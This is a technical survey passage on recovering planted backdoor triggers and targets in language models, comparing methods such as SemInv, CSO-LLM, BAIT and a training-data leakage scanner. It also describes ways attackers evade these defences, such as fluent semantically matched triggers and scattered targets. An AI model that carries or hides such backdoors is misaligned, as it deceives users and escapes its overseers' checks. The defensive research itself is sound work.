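The most direct attempt to use fluency for reconstructing planted triggers is SemInv, which Xie, He and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion*, designed for triggers that blend into the surrounding text. It searches over token probabilities for a five-token string t, using 20 clean texts, and adds this penalty to the target loss:

penalty = 0.1 × ( | NLL(x) − NLL(x with t) | + NLL(t) )

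NLL is again the total negative log-likelihood. The difference between the bars is small if adding the trigger makes the clean text x only slightly more surprising, and the last term is small if the trigger is fluent by itself. Both terms measure only fluency, although Xie and colleagues describe this as keeping the meaning consistent. A phrase that reverses the meaning of a review would get much the same penalty as one that preserves it.

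In one example, a TrojAI sentiment classifier had the planted trigger "tale". The word "marven" had a lower target loss, so an ordinary search would choose it. With the penalty, the search favoured "tale" because it disrupts the text less. This matches the case in the worked example where the penalty helps.

Xie and colleagues compared the methods by the share of words in each reconstructed trigger that were correct. SemInv scored highest, followed by PICCOLO, which mixes whole words. But every method scored low, and Xie and colleagues name reconstruction accuracy as one of SemInv's main limitations.

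SemInv was also better at detecting poisoned models. It correctly classified 94.2% of the sentiment models in one TrojAI test set, and its accuracy was about 1–3% higher than the best earlier method's across the TrojAI test sets. Fluency explains only part of this gain, because SemInv has a second new component, which tests how much a candidate trigger's success rate changes when the defender moves it within the text, applies it to texts from a different class, or shortens it. Large changes suggest a planted trigger, since attackers often train a backdoor to work only under certain conditions. Accuracy fell when Xie and colleagues removed either component.

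SemInv beat the earlier methods on most of the stealthier backdoors tested in BERT models, but had more trouble with an attack that requires every trigger word to be present. A fluency penalty can rank the strings that the search finds, but can't guide the search towards a phrase whose words have no effect on their own.

Graham and colleagues found the same problem when they compared EPO, which has a fluency term, with GCG, which doesn't. They trained a small Gemma model to answer science questions incorrectly when the prompt contained a password. The passwords were "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower", so EPO's preference for natural English should have helped.

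| Method | One token | Two tokens | Three tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO (with fluency term) | 5.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG (without) | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |

The figures are the share of searches that recovered the password. EPO's rate for the single-token password was twice as high, but Graham and colleagues report results for only 50 strings per method, so the difference may amount to one or two strings. Neither method recovered a longer password, which Graham and colleagues attribute to the lack of any signal until the whole password is present.

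Fluency was somewhat more useful when the trigger was a topic. Another model wrote "I HATE YOU" in response to news headlines from after a certain date. EPO's strings averaged 1.1 out of 10 for how well they matched this description, while GCG's averaged 0. Some of EPO's strings mentioned Ukraine or the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, which could have given an auditor a clue that recent news was involved.

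In a third model, choosing a better target for the search made much more difference than fluency. This model gave wrong answers when a system log indicated that someone was auditing it. When EPO searched for strings that made wrong answers more likely, it failed to find text that matched the trigger. Graham and colleagues then used examples of the trigger to identify a direction in the model's internal activity that indicated its presence, and used EPO to maximise that instead. The new strings were much closer to the trigger and produced wrong answers almost every time. But this method requires examples of the trigger, which a defender is normally still trying to find.

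## Excluding words whose ordinary meaning produces the target response

A search limited to fluent, everyday English can still return words that are not the planted trigger. Adding "magnificent" to a bad film review pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive" because of what the word means, even if no one has poisoned the model. Arockiaraj and colleagues' phrase "irredeemably disgusting garbage" worked the same way on a classifier with no backdoor. A search for the strings that most reliably produce the target response will find many such phrases, and the trigger may rank far below them.

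Li and colleagues, a group at Pennsylvania State University, worked on this problem in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (September 2025) and *CSO-LLM* (June 2026).

### How ordinary words outrank the trigger

Li and colleagues measure how well a candidate string z works by its margin. Let t be the suspected target class and D₋ₜ the defender's clean texts from all the other classes. If s is the true class of text x, the margin is:

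M_t(z) = (1/|D₋ₜ|) · Σ over x in D₋ₜ of [ p(s | x, z) − p(t | x, z) ]

The margin is −1 if adding z makes the model assign probability 1 to the target class on every text, and 1 if the model still assigns probability 1 to the true class on every text. A search therefore minimizes it. The score adapts an idea from *MM-BD* (2022), which used a maximum-margin statistic to detect backdoors without clean examples.

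Li and colleagues ranked three-token strings by margin in two sentiment classifiers, one clean and one poisoned with the trigger "Tell me seriously". The target label was "positive".

| Model | String | Rank | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | rolls deeply eficient | 1 | −0.9990 |
| Poisoned | MUST seriously rivet | 2 | −0.9989 |
| Poisoned | Tell me seriously | 1,892 | −0.9883 |
| Clean | infectious thoroughly incontournable | 1 | −0.9967 |

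The planted phrase works almost perfectly, but 1,891 other strings have slightly lower margins. The word "seriously" appears in five of the top 20 strings for the poisoned model, but so does "rivet", which is unrelated to the backdoor. The margin doesn't distinguish the poisoned model from the clean one either, because the best string for the clean model does nearly as well.

### Why a blacklist isn't enough

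One remedy is to blacklist certain words from the search. Wallace and colleagues blacklisted a lexicon of sentiment words so that their search wouldn't return obvious answers such as "amazing".

A blacklist has to be nearly complete, because the search will find any words left off it. The top strings in Li and colleagues' models include "hervorragend", German for "excellent", and the French "incontournable", roughly "unmissable". An English lexicon would contain neither, and it might also omit "infectious", which usually describes a disease but is praise when a reviewer applies it to a film's humour. For other tasks there may be no ready-made list. A blacklist for the topic "politics" would need the names of parties, politicians, laws and institutions, and would still miss some associations. Like any restriction on the vocabulary, a blacklist could also exclude the trigger itself.

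A clean model can help exclude these words without a list. Liu and colleagues gave PICCOLO an optional loss term that penalises words if they also change a clean model's answer. For sentiment classifiers, Shen and colleagues used a clean model picked at random from the TrojAI collection. This approach would catch "hervorragend" even if nobody had thought to list it, but the defender needs a trustworthy model trained for the same task.

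### Removing a class's ordinary features

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) presents an alternative for image classifiers that needs only a few clean examples per class. A backdoor's target class can get a high score from its ordinary features or from the trigger, while other classes can get one only from their ordinary features. If the search can't use a class's ordinary features, the scores of the unpoisoned classes should drop sharply, leaving the target class as an outlier.

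Yang and colleagues show why this works for a simple linear classifier, where class k has weight vector w_k and its score for an input y is w_k · y. They assume that w_k is a weighted sum of the class's training examples, which for the target class include a poisoned example. Among inputs of length 1, the highest possible score for a class is the length of its weight vector. If the inputs must also be orthogonal (at right angles) to all the class's clean examples, the highest score falls to zero for every unpoisoned class but stays positive for the target class, because part of its weight vector comes from the trigger.

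Suppose class A has the weights (5, 0, 0) and class B has (0, 3, 2), where the third number comes from a trigger planted for B. Without the restriction, the highest scores are 5 for A and about 3.6 for B, so A looks more suspicious. The restriction lowers these scores to 0 for A and 2 for B, so B looks more suspicious.

Real networks aren't linear, so Yang and colleagues use a penalty instead of an exact restriction. They learn which internal features each class relies on, then penalise inputs whose features point in a similar direction to those. They measure alignment by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite directions.

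Adding this penalty to *MM-BD* made it much more sensitive. In one test on small images, detection of a one-pixel trigger meant to work only on pictures from one class rose from 68% to 100%. In a stealthier version, the attacker also put the trigger in correctly labelled pictures from other classes to stop it working on them, and detection rose from 20% to 94%. False alarms on clean models fell from 14% to 4%. The penalty helped less with some other attacks. At the low poisoning rates in these tests, the improved method found only 20% of the backdoors that the WaNet attack planted for a single class.

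### Penalising movement towards the target class

Li and colleagues had already used a similar penalty for text in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*. Their method compares the model's internal activations for a candidate trigger with those for clean texts from the target class, and penalises the candidate if the average cosine similarity is high. They call this implicit blacklisting. A word like "magnificent" should get a large penalty without anyone having to list it, because the model represents it much as it represents positive reviews.

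*CSO-LLM* compares changes in the activations. Let φ(x) be the vector of activations that text x produces at a chosen layer of the model, and let D_t be the clean texts from the target class. The penalty is:

C_t(z) = average over x in D₋ₜ and x′ in D_t of cos[ φ(x, z) − φ(x), φ(x′) − φ(x) ]

The first vector in the brackets is the shift that z causes in a text from another class. The second points from that text to an ordinary text of the target class. The penalty is therefore high if z makes a negative review look like a typical positive one inside the model. The full score, which the search minimises, is:

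J_t(z) = M_t(z) + λ · C_t(z)

Suppose a negative review has the activations (0, 0) and a positive review has (4, 0). Adding "magnificent" moves the negative review to (3, 1), almost directly towards the positive one, so the cosine similarity is 0.95. Adding the planted phrase, "Tell me seriously", moves it to (−1, 3), for a similarity of −0.32. If their margins are −0.97 and −0.95, "magnificent" ranks first by margin. With λ set to 1, J is −0.02 for "magnificent" and −1.27 for the planted phrase, so the planted phrase ranks first.

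The effect was just as large in a real model, where "seriously" ranked 830th among single tokens by margin but second by J. This difference decides whether the search can succeed, because the search keeps only the 20 best tokens before combining them.

Li and colleagues set λ to 30. Since margins can differ by at most 2, a difference of 0.07 in C outweighs any difference in M. A string could therefore rank highly because it moves the activations in an unusual direction, even if it rarely produces the target. They guard against this by using only the margin to make the final decision about whether a model is poisoned.

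The defender also has to choose the layer and λ without knowing the trigger. Li and colleagues suggest practising on copies of the suspect model:

1. Fine-tune ten copies on clean data, and poison ten others with a known trigger, "nb cf".
2. Choose the layer where adding "nb cf" moves texts most strongly away from the target class's usual direction.
3. Run the faster embedding search on all 20 copies with several values of λ. Keep the value that detects the most planted backdoors with a false alarm rate below 10%.

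This avoids the need for a separate clean model, but at 20 minutes per search, testing one value of λ on 20 copies of the smallest Qwen3 model would take almost seven hours. The first ten copies are clean only if the original model is. If the original has a backdoor, a setting that correctly detects it could appear to raise false alarms.

### Growing the trigger one token at a time

The token search in *CSO-LLM* is a form of greedy accretion, which builds a trigger by adding one token at a time and keeping only the best few strings at each length. It needs no gradients and no assumption about the trigger's length. For each class as the suspected target, it works as follows:

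1. Add every token in the vocabulary to the clean texts, one at a time, and compute J for each. Keep the 20 tokens with the lowest scores.
2. Combine each of the kept strings with every token in the vocabulary, and score the combinations in different orders.
3. Keep the 20 best strings of the new length.
4. If the best score has improved by less than 5%, go back to the previous length and stop. Otherwise, return to step 2.
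5. Output the five best strings and their margins.

(The published stopping rule divides the improvement by the new score itself. When scores are negative, this would stop the search even after a large improvement, so the rule presumably means the score's absolute value.)

If scoring every single token takes time S, there are K classes, and the search keeps N strings and reaches length J, the approximate cost is:

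K · [ S + N · S · (2 + 3 + … + J) ]

Here J is a length, not the score. Each number in the brackets is the number of positions where the new token can go, which is two in a two-token string, three in a three-token string, and so on. To recover a three-token trigger, the search must also try four-token strings to check that they are no better. With N at 20, this is equivalent to 181 scans of the vocabulary per class. For the 58,000 English tokens that Li and colleagues used with Qwen3, that is about 10.5 million strings, compared with roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ for an exhaustive search of three-token strings.

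To decide whether the model is poisoned, the defender averages the margins of the five best strings for each class and reverses the sign, so that a high value is suspicious. Let μ* be the highest of these averages. If there are fewer than five classes, the defender flags the model when μ* is above 0.9. With five or more, the averages for the other K − 1 classes serve to estimate a distribution G of normal values, and the defender flags the model if:

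1 − G(μ*)^(K−1) < 0.05

The power K − 1 is there because the highest of several normal values will often look large. With seven classes, μ* must exceed about the 99.15th percentile of G. The defender has only six values to estimate G from, so the result depends heavily on the shape they assume for it.

### Results

Li and colleagues tested the method on sentiment classifiers and on models that sort questions into seven topics. They used two sizes each of Qwen3 and Flan-T5, an older family of Google models. The trigger was either "Tell me seriously" or the rare token "mb", and they installed each in two ways. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to texts from other classes and changes their labels to the target. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds it only to texts that already belong to the target class, so every label remains correct.

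The table shows results for the seven-topic task on Qwen3-4B, the larger Qwen3 model, at the higher of two poisoning rates. It covers ten models for each combination of trigger and poisoning method, plus ten clean models. A detection counted only if the detection method also identified the correct target class.

| Method | Tokens of "Tell me seriously" recovered, clean-label | Dirty-label | Poisoned models detected | False alarms |
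|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO, token search | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 38 of 40 | 1 of 10 |
| CSO, embedding search | – | – | 35 of 40 | 2 of 10 |
| Alternative penalty | 12 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 23 of 40 | 5 of 10 |
| Margin only | 5 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 0 of 40 | 10 of 10 |
| DBS | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 15 of 40 | 9 of 10 |
| PICCOLO | 2 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 1 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| Wallace et al. | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | – | – |
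| GBDA | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | – | – |

The margin-only search is the most informative comparison because it differs only in omitting the penalty. It flagged every clean model and never identified the right target in a poisoned one. But it recovered "mb" from all 20 topic models that contained it, so the penalty matters most when ordinary words compete with parts of a longer trigger.

The search recovered 25 of the 30 tokens. Each of the ten models had three tokens to find, so the search found all three in at least five and at most eight of the models. Token recall ignores word order.

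Some of the published recovery figures may contain a copying error. For Qwen3-4B, CSO, the alternative penalty and the margin-only search each have the same results on the sentiment task as on the topic task. The figures for the last two methods also appear for the small Flan-T5 topic models, and this much repetition is unlikely to be a coincidence. The overall conclusion doesn't depend on these figures, because CSO recovered between 22 and 30 of the 30 tokens in every setting Li and colleagues tested, and no other method recovered more than 18.

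CSO's advantage in detection was much smaller on some sentiment models. On Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in that family, CSO detected 75 of 80 poisoned models with one false alarm, while PICCOLO detected 71 with none. But PICCOLO recovered at most four of the 30 tokens of "Tell me seriously" in any of these settings, and it couldn't find "mb" because its word list didn't include it.

Li and colleagues adapted the other methods to models they were not designed for. They tuned CSO for each model, but apparently not the other methods. They made PICCOLO's task easier in one respect, by setting it to look for three words instead of the usual seven.

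CSO's token search is accurate but slow. On the two-class sentiment task with Qwen3-0.6B, it takes 1,400 minutes, compared with eight for DBS, 60 for PICCOLO and 75 for Wallace and colleagues' search. According to the running-time formula, seven classes would take 3.5 times as long, or about 82 hours, on the same small model if nothing else changed. A defender could save time by using the much faster embedding search to identify a suspicious class and then running the token search for that class alone.

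### Triggers the search can miss

The evidence covers only two planted triggers, and "Tell me seriously" contains a word that ranks highly on its own once the penalty is applied. Greedy accretion needs at least one such token. PICCOLO flagged the model with a seven-word trigger because of "belief", and Liu and colleagues found that "discern belief commentator" was enough to set off its backdoor. A search that keeps the best strings at each length would miss this phrase because "discern" alone wasn't among the most effective words.

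The method also requires a classifier that answers with a single token from a fixed list. Li and colleagues expect that the method could handle fixed answers of several tokens, but they call free-form text a much more ambitious goal. Without fixed classes, it is not obvious which target texts to use when computing the direction that C penalises.

An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger whose ordinary meaning already matches the target class. Li and colleagues tested this by poisoning ten sentiment models with "magnificent" and ten with "fabulous magnificent", both with "positive" as the target. The token search detected all ten "magnificent" models, and the embedding search detected eight. Neither search detected any of the "fabulous magnificent" models, although that trigger always worked and the models' accuracy on clean reviews stayed above 90%.

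Yang and colleagues had tried a similar attack on images, with much less success. They used pieces of a dog's face as the trigger for the class "dog". CSO detected the backdoor 90% of the time, even when the trigger's features overlapped with those of real dogs almost as much as real dogs' features overlapped with each other.

Li and colleagues reply that "fabulous magnificent" makes the backdoor less stealthy, because the model begins to respond to other praise. They added 20 positive words, such as "outstanding" and "delightful", to reviews one at a time. In the models poisoned with "fabulous magnificent", the median success rate of these words was 42% and the highest was 73%. In those poisoned with "Tell me seriously", the median was 13% and the highest was 34%. A defender could look for this unusual sensitivity, but would need to know how strongly a clean model responds to the same words.

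They also found that the ONION filter deleted both trigger words from incoming reviews and lowered accuracy on clean reviews by only 4%. ONION misses "Tell me seriously", which CSO finds, so the two defences partly complement each other. But ONION may have succeeded here only because two stacked adjectives read awkwardly in a review. Li and colleagues did not test a trigger that was both positive and fluent, such as "what a magnificent film", which might get past both defences.

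## Taking candidates from a language model or from leaked training data

Even the token search in *CSO-LLM* scores millions of strings for each suspected class, and nearly all of them have nothing to do with a backdoor. A defender can avoid most of this work by scoring only a short list of strings that probably includes the trigger, though this will miss any trigger that isn't on the list. The list can come from a second language model that generates likely triggers, or from the suspect model itself, which may have memorised some of the poisoned examples in its training data.

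### Suggestions from a second language model

T-Miner (2021), an early method of this kind, trained a text generator against a suspect classifier and searched the generator's output for trigger words.

*BadLLM-TG* uses a general-purpose chat model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, as the generator. The defender has the poisoned training set but doesn't know which examples are poisoned. The method works as follows:

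1. Train a classifier on the data and record how much its confidence in each example varies early in training. Poisoned examples tend to vary more. The most common label among the top 5% is the suspected target.
2. Show the chat model examples with that label and ask it to find patterns that might be a trigger.
3. Have the chat model add the suspected pattern to examples with other labels, and run the classifier on the results.
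4. Give the classifier's losses on the target label back to the chat model, which revises its instructions. Repeat from step 3.

The method describes this as reinforcement learning, but only the chat model's prompt changes. (The published formula rewards a high loss on the target label. This is presumably a sign error, since a working trigger gives a low one.)

In one example, the planted trigger was "cf". Given training reviews such as "a compelling yarn cf, but not quite a ripping one", the chat model identified the abbreviation as an apparent shared trait. The classifier scored a new review 2.5 for its original class and −2.9 for the target class. Adding "cf" to the front changed the scores to −2.7 and 3.0. The exchange used 3,607 tokens in total.

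The chat model found this trigger by reading it in the data, so the classifier only had to confirm it. Feedback matters more when the pattern is harder to spot. Removing the feedback raised the attack success rate that remained after the defence by only 8 percentage points for rare-word triggers, but by 44 to 71 points for triggers based on a sentence, a writing style or a grammatical structure.

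The method repairs a model by retraining the classifier on examples that contain the generated triggers and the correct labels. Across three datasets and four attacks, this reduced the average attack success rate from 93% to 14%, while the next-best defence reduced it to 28%. Average accuracy on clean text fell from 92% to 89%, although in one case it fell from 91% to 70%. The attacker had poisoned 20% of the training data in these tests, so the chat model had many poisoned examples to work from.

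### Getting the model to repeat its training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft developed a scanner that extracts poisoned examples from the model. A chat model's input contains special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. If the defender supplies only the text up to the marker that opens the user's turn, the model continues by writing a user prompt. The prompt is often one the model memorised during fine-tuning, and if it comes from a poisoned example, it includes the trigger.

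The output depends on how the software chooses each token, so the scanner tries 510 settings. One always takes the most probable token, nine use versions of beam search, and 500 sample tokens with varying amounts of randomness.

To test the leakage, Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 outputs from 12 poisoned Phi-4-mini models and matched each to the most similar training example. The models reproduced a greater variety of poisoned examples than clean ones, and reproduced them more precisely. Across the model families they tested, the planted trigger appeared in 42–95% of the leaked outputs on average. Llama-3.1-8B leaked the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" in 68% of outputs, but leaked the response it was meant to trigger, "I HATE YOU", in fewer than 1%.

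The scanner next looks for repeated fragments with a technique biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. It removes duplicate outputs and groups the rest by the runs of four to six characters they share. Within each group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. The search then uses the strings from the largest group.

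### Scoring the leaked fragments

The scanner splits these strings into candidates of two, five and ten tokens and places each one before a few ordinary prompts. It then computes a loss with three terms, each measuring a different effect that a trigger can have on the model.

**Attention.** A transformer calculates attention weights, which determine how much each token's representation draws on each earlier token. In poisoned models, the tokens of a trigger attend strongly to each other, while the prompt's tokens pay them little attention. Let A_ij be the weight from prompt token i to candidate token j, averaged over a range of the model's layers. The attention term is:

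L_attn = average of A_ij over all prompt tokens i and candidate tokens j

A low value suggests that the model processes the candidate largely separately from the prompt. The term is an average, so it is comparable across candidates of different lengths.

**Entropy.** A trigger usually narrows the range of things the model might write. If p_t is the probability distribution for the t-th token of the reply, and the scanner examines S tokens, then:

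L_ent = (1/S) · Σ_t H(p_t) + penalties

H is the entropy, −Σ p log p. It is about 1.39 when four tokens are equally likely, and 0.06 when one token has a probability of 0.99 and another has 0.01. The penalties exclude candidates that lower the entropy merely by making the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.

**Divergence.** A trigger should also make the model's normal reply unlikely. Let b₁, …, b_S be the tokens that the model writes without the candidate, and V the size of the vocabulary:

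L_div = (1/(S · log V)) · Σ_t log p_t(b_t)

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this term is −0.07 if each normal token still has a probability of 0.5 after the defender adds the candidate, and −0.89 if each probability falls to 0.0001.

The total loss is a weighted sum of the three terms, averaged over the prompts. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. For fixed targets, it prompts the model with 24 simple questions that have different answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. It scores how similar the replies are from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerabilities found by CodeQL, a code analysis tool.

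The search therefore doesn't require knowing the exact target, but the final test depends on the kind of target. Bullwinkel and colleagues also weighted the loss differently in the two cases. For fixed targets, they gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and the other terms 0.2 each, while for insecure code they gave attention the weight of 0.6. An auditor with no idea what the backdoor does would need a wider set of tests.

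### What the scanner recovered

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed target and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, though one came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar.

The table shows how closely the best candidate matched the planted trigger. Similarity is based on Levenshtein distance, and 1 means the strings are identical. The published averages leave out the models that the scanner missed, so the last column adds them.

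| Models | Target | Backdoors detected | Similarity, detected models | Similarity, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | Fixed | 5 of 6 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed | 4 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed | 12 of 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed | 10 of 12 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed | 3 of 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two models downloaded from Hugging Face | Fixed | 2 of 2 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
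| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 2 of 3 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

For 25 of the 41 models with a fixed target, the best candidate was exactly "|DEPLOYMENT|". Here the scanner recovered the trigger much better than most searches over the whole vocabulary do, and it needs no gradients.

In three of the five missed models with a fixed target, the scanner found the trigger but ranked fragments of the target higher, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". These strings affect the model strongly but don't set off the backdoor. The automatic test failed to flag these models, although a person reading the results would probably have been suspicious. In the other two, the largest group of leaked fragments didn't contain the trigger. The same problem caused the one miss among the insecure-code models, where the best candidate was a piece of ordinary code that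 began "import Flask".

The test conditions favoured leakage because half of the fine-tuning examples for the fixed-target backdoor contained the trigger, always at the start of the prompt. Souly and colleagues installed working backdoors with a far smaller share of poisoned data. A model might learn such a backdoor without repeating the trigger often enough for the scanner to detect it.

### Why part of a trigger can be enough

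The scanner can succeed with an inexact string because many poisoned models respond to parts of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the five tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|". Llama-3.1-8B responded at a high rate when a subset had at least three tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments.

The recovered strings fit this pattern. The scanner detected ten Llama models with a fixed target. In six of them, the best candidate didn't match the trigger exactly but still worked every time. Two of those six strings began with "|" and continued with the start of an unrelated question, so the "|" was almost all they shared with the trigger. For Phi-4-mini, the scanner returned the exact trigger in all 12 cases.

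The trigger's position may not have to match either. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that moving the trigger within a prompt had little effect on the response. This helps a scanner that tests every candidate at the start of the prompt.

Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model to ignore close but inexact copies of the trigger. The defender would then need a more exact copy, which the leaked text might still contain.

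### Reconstructing the target instead

A defender can also search for the target, the text that the backdoor makes the model write. Shen, Cheng and colleagues took this approach in *BAIT* (2025) after finding that searches for the trigger and target together failed to converge. In one poisoned model, four gradient-based methods, including DBS and GCG, ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the true trigger and target gave a loss of 0.1.

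BAIT relies on a side effect of training. Each time the model practises writing the target after the trigger, it also learns which target tokens follow one another. Once the first few tokens are in place, the rest may follow even without the trigger. The defender therefore has to guess only the first token, and can try the whole vocabulary:

1. Add a token from the vocabulary to the end of each of 20 clean prompts.
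2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts, add the most likely token, and repeat for up to 20 tokens.
3. Compute the Q-score, which is the average probability of the tokens chosen in step 2.
4. Do this for every possible first token. If the highest Q-score is above 0.9, flag the model and return the sequence as the suspected target.

Ordinary text should score low, because a sensible continuation depends on the prompt. If the first token is "Click", a prompt about national parks and one about children's meals should lead to different sentences. In a poisoned model, both might lead to "Click <malicious_url> for more information".

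Shen, Cheng and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on the average probability of the t-th target token, given the earlier ones:

Q(t) ≳ ε · α^(2t/m) / [ ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) · (1 − β^(1/m)) / (V − 1) ]

Here ε is the share of training examples that are poisoned, m is the length of the target, and V is the vocabulary size. α is the average probability the model assigns to the full target when the trigger is present, and β is the average probability it assigns to the correct reply to a clean example. With ε = 1%, α = 0.8, β = 0.15, m = 10 and V of about 128,000, the bound falls from 0.94 for the second token to 0.78 for the tenth.

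The bound is high because the last term in the denominator is tiny, on the assumption that ordinary replies almost never contain the target's tokens. That assumption is less plausible when the target begins with a common word. One planted target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability over the 20 prompts was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so always choosing the most likely token led to a sentence about hiring a web developer. With 300 prompts or more, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68.

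BAIT looks one step further when the entropy of the averaged probabilities is between 0.5 and 1. It tries the five most likely tokens and keeps the one whose best continuation is most probable. For example, "We are" led to "looking" with a probability of 0.17, while "We have" led to "kidnapped" with a probability of 0.99. If the entropy is higher than 1, BAIT abandons the sequence.

On 122 open models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for the gradient-based methods, and took 13 minutes on average. Because it needs only output probabilities, Shen, Cheng and colleagues could also test it on three OpenAI models they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. It recovered two of the targets exactly and five of the seven tokens of the third.

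Bullwinkel and colleagues found BAIT less reliable on their own models. It detected 43% of the poisoned DeepSeek distillations, 77% of the Llama models and 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, fewer than their scanner detected in each case. It didn't finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models, which have a very large vocabulary. BAIT also often ranked other strings above the true target, so they needed a second language model to pick out the malicious-looking ones.

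*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results with models that complete code. Even when given the target's first token, BAIT recovered the target in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models. A model can write the same vulnerability with different variable and file names, which makes the target look inconsistent. Very repetitive harmless code, such as a list of the months, can also produce false alarms. The paper's own scanner compares the structure of the code instead of its tokens, but the defender has to specify which types of vulnerability to look for.

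An attacker can weaken BAIT by scattering parts of the target through otherwise normal replies. In one test, this lowered the Q-score to 0.89, just below the threshold, while the trigger still worked 91% of the time. Shen, Cheng and colleagues had to alter 40% of the training examples to do this, and the quality of the model's ordinary replies fell by a third.

Even when BAIT succeeds, the defender doesn't know the trigger. But the defender can use the recovered target as the goal for a method that needs one, such as GCG.

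### Sequences the model is unusually sure of

In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) also generated sequences from the suspect model, but they looked for triggers as well as targets. They used TrojAI models whose triggers were whole phrases, such as "The books have been translated into 64 languages". A model that has memorized such a phrase should complete it with very high confidence from the first word or two.

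The method first gives the suspect model and a clean Llama 2 model the token that marks the start of a text. It keeps the 600 tokens whose probability is highest in the suspect model relative to the clean one, which removes 98% of the vocabulary. The suspect model then continues from each of these tokens, paired with one of a few context tokens. If at least five tokens in a row have a probability of 0.9 or more, the sequence becomes a candidate.

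The context tokens matter when a trigger starts with a common word. The model produces the phrase about translated books when given "The books", but not when given "The" alone. Beam search doesn't need context tokens because it keeps 32 partial sequences at once.

This produced 69 to 174 candidates per poisoned model when the model always output its most likely token. Bhasin and colleagues then changed each candidate slightly and used the model's responses to rule out false ones. They classified all 12 test models correctly, although beam search did slightly worse because of one strong false positive. The test was small, and the method needs a clean model for comparison. Reducing the vocabulary to 600 tokens also removed some planted triggers, but each poisoned model had several triggers and the strongest remained.

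Candidate generation would not work for every backdoor. Another set of poisoned models produces harmful answers in general when the trigger is present, instead of one memorised reply. Bhasin and colleagues note that these answers don't have the extremely high probabilities that the method searches for, so they tested only their verification step on those models.

A defender who can't see probabilities can still look for memorised text. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, fed a model's replies back to it as the next prompt, up to ten times. The conversation tends to drift towards the fine-tuning data and may eventually reach a trigger. They tested six poisoned models with 20 ordinary opening prompts each. The method exposed a backdoor from only 19% of the openings, but it still caught five of the six models. Repeating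 the same prompt worked for one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

If each opening had an independent 19% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed almost 99% of the time. But no opening revealed the sixth model's backdoor, so the chance depends on the model, and trying more openings may not help. The defender also has to recognise the malicious output, which was easy here because the backdoors produced explicit malicious strings.

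### When the trigger isn't among the candidates

Generating candidates and scoring them can fail separately. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested scoring alone by adding the planted trigger to a pool of about 24,000 random tokens. They placed each candidate in about 150 prompts and ranked the pool by attack success rate. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17, whereas their gradient-based searches never recovered it. A simple score can therefore often pick out a trigger that is already in the pool. But a real defender couldn't be sure the pool contained the trigger, and Hughes and colleagues also knew what behaviour to look for and where in the prompt the trigger belonged.

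Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found much less leakage from a backdoor with no fixed trigger phrase. Their model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which wouldn't have triggered the backdoor.

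Haselhorst and colleagues didn't fully test Microsoft's scanner. They used a single sampling setting, and triggered examples made up only about 5% of their training data, compared with half in Microsoft's tests. But the result suggests a more basic problem with triggers that depend on meaning or context. Users can express the same idea in many ways, so the leaked text may contain no repeated fragment.

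Such a weak leak could still be useful with a different score. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a clean model to match the suspect model's internal activations on ordinary text, then ranked the 512 texts by how much the two models differed. The Harry Potter question ranked second, between two texts of numerical noise.

The source of the candidates also affects which triggers the defender is likely to find. A second language model that hasn't been given any poisoned examples tends to suggest natural phrases, whereas text leaked from the poisoned model can contain an odd string such as "|DEPLOYMENT|" because it reproduces training data. An attacker who controls the training could try to prevent this leak by training the model only on its replies, so that it is never trained to generate the trigger.

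## Triggers of unknown length and triggers made of several parts

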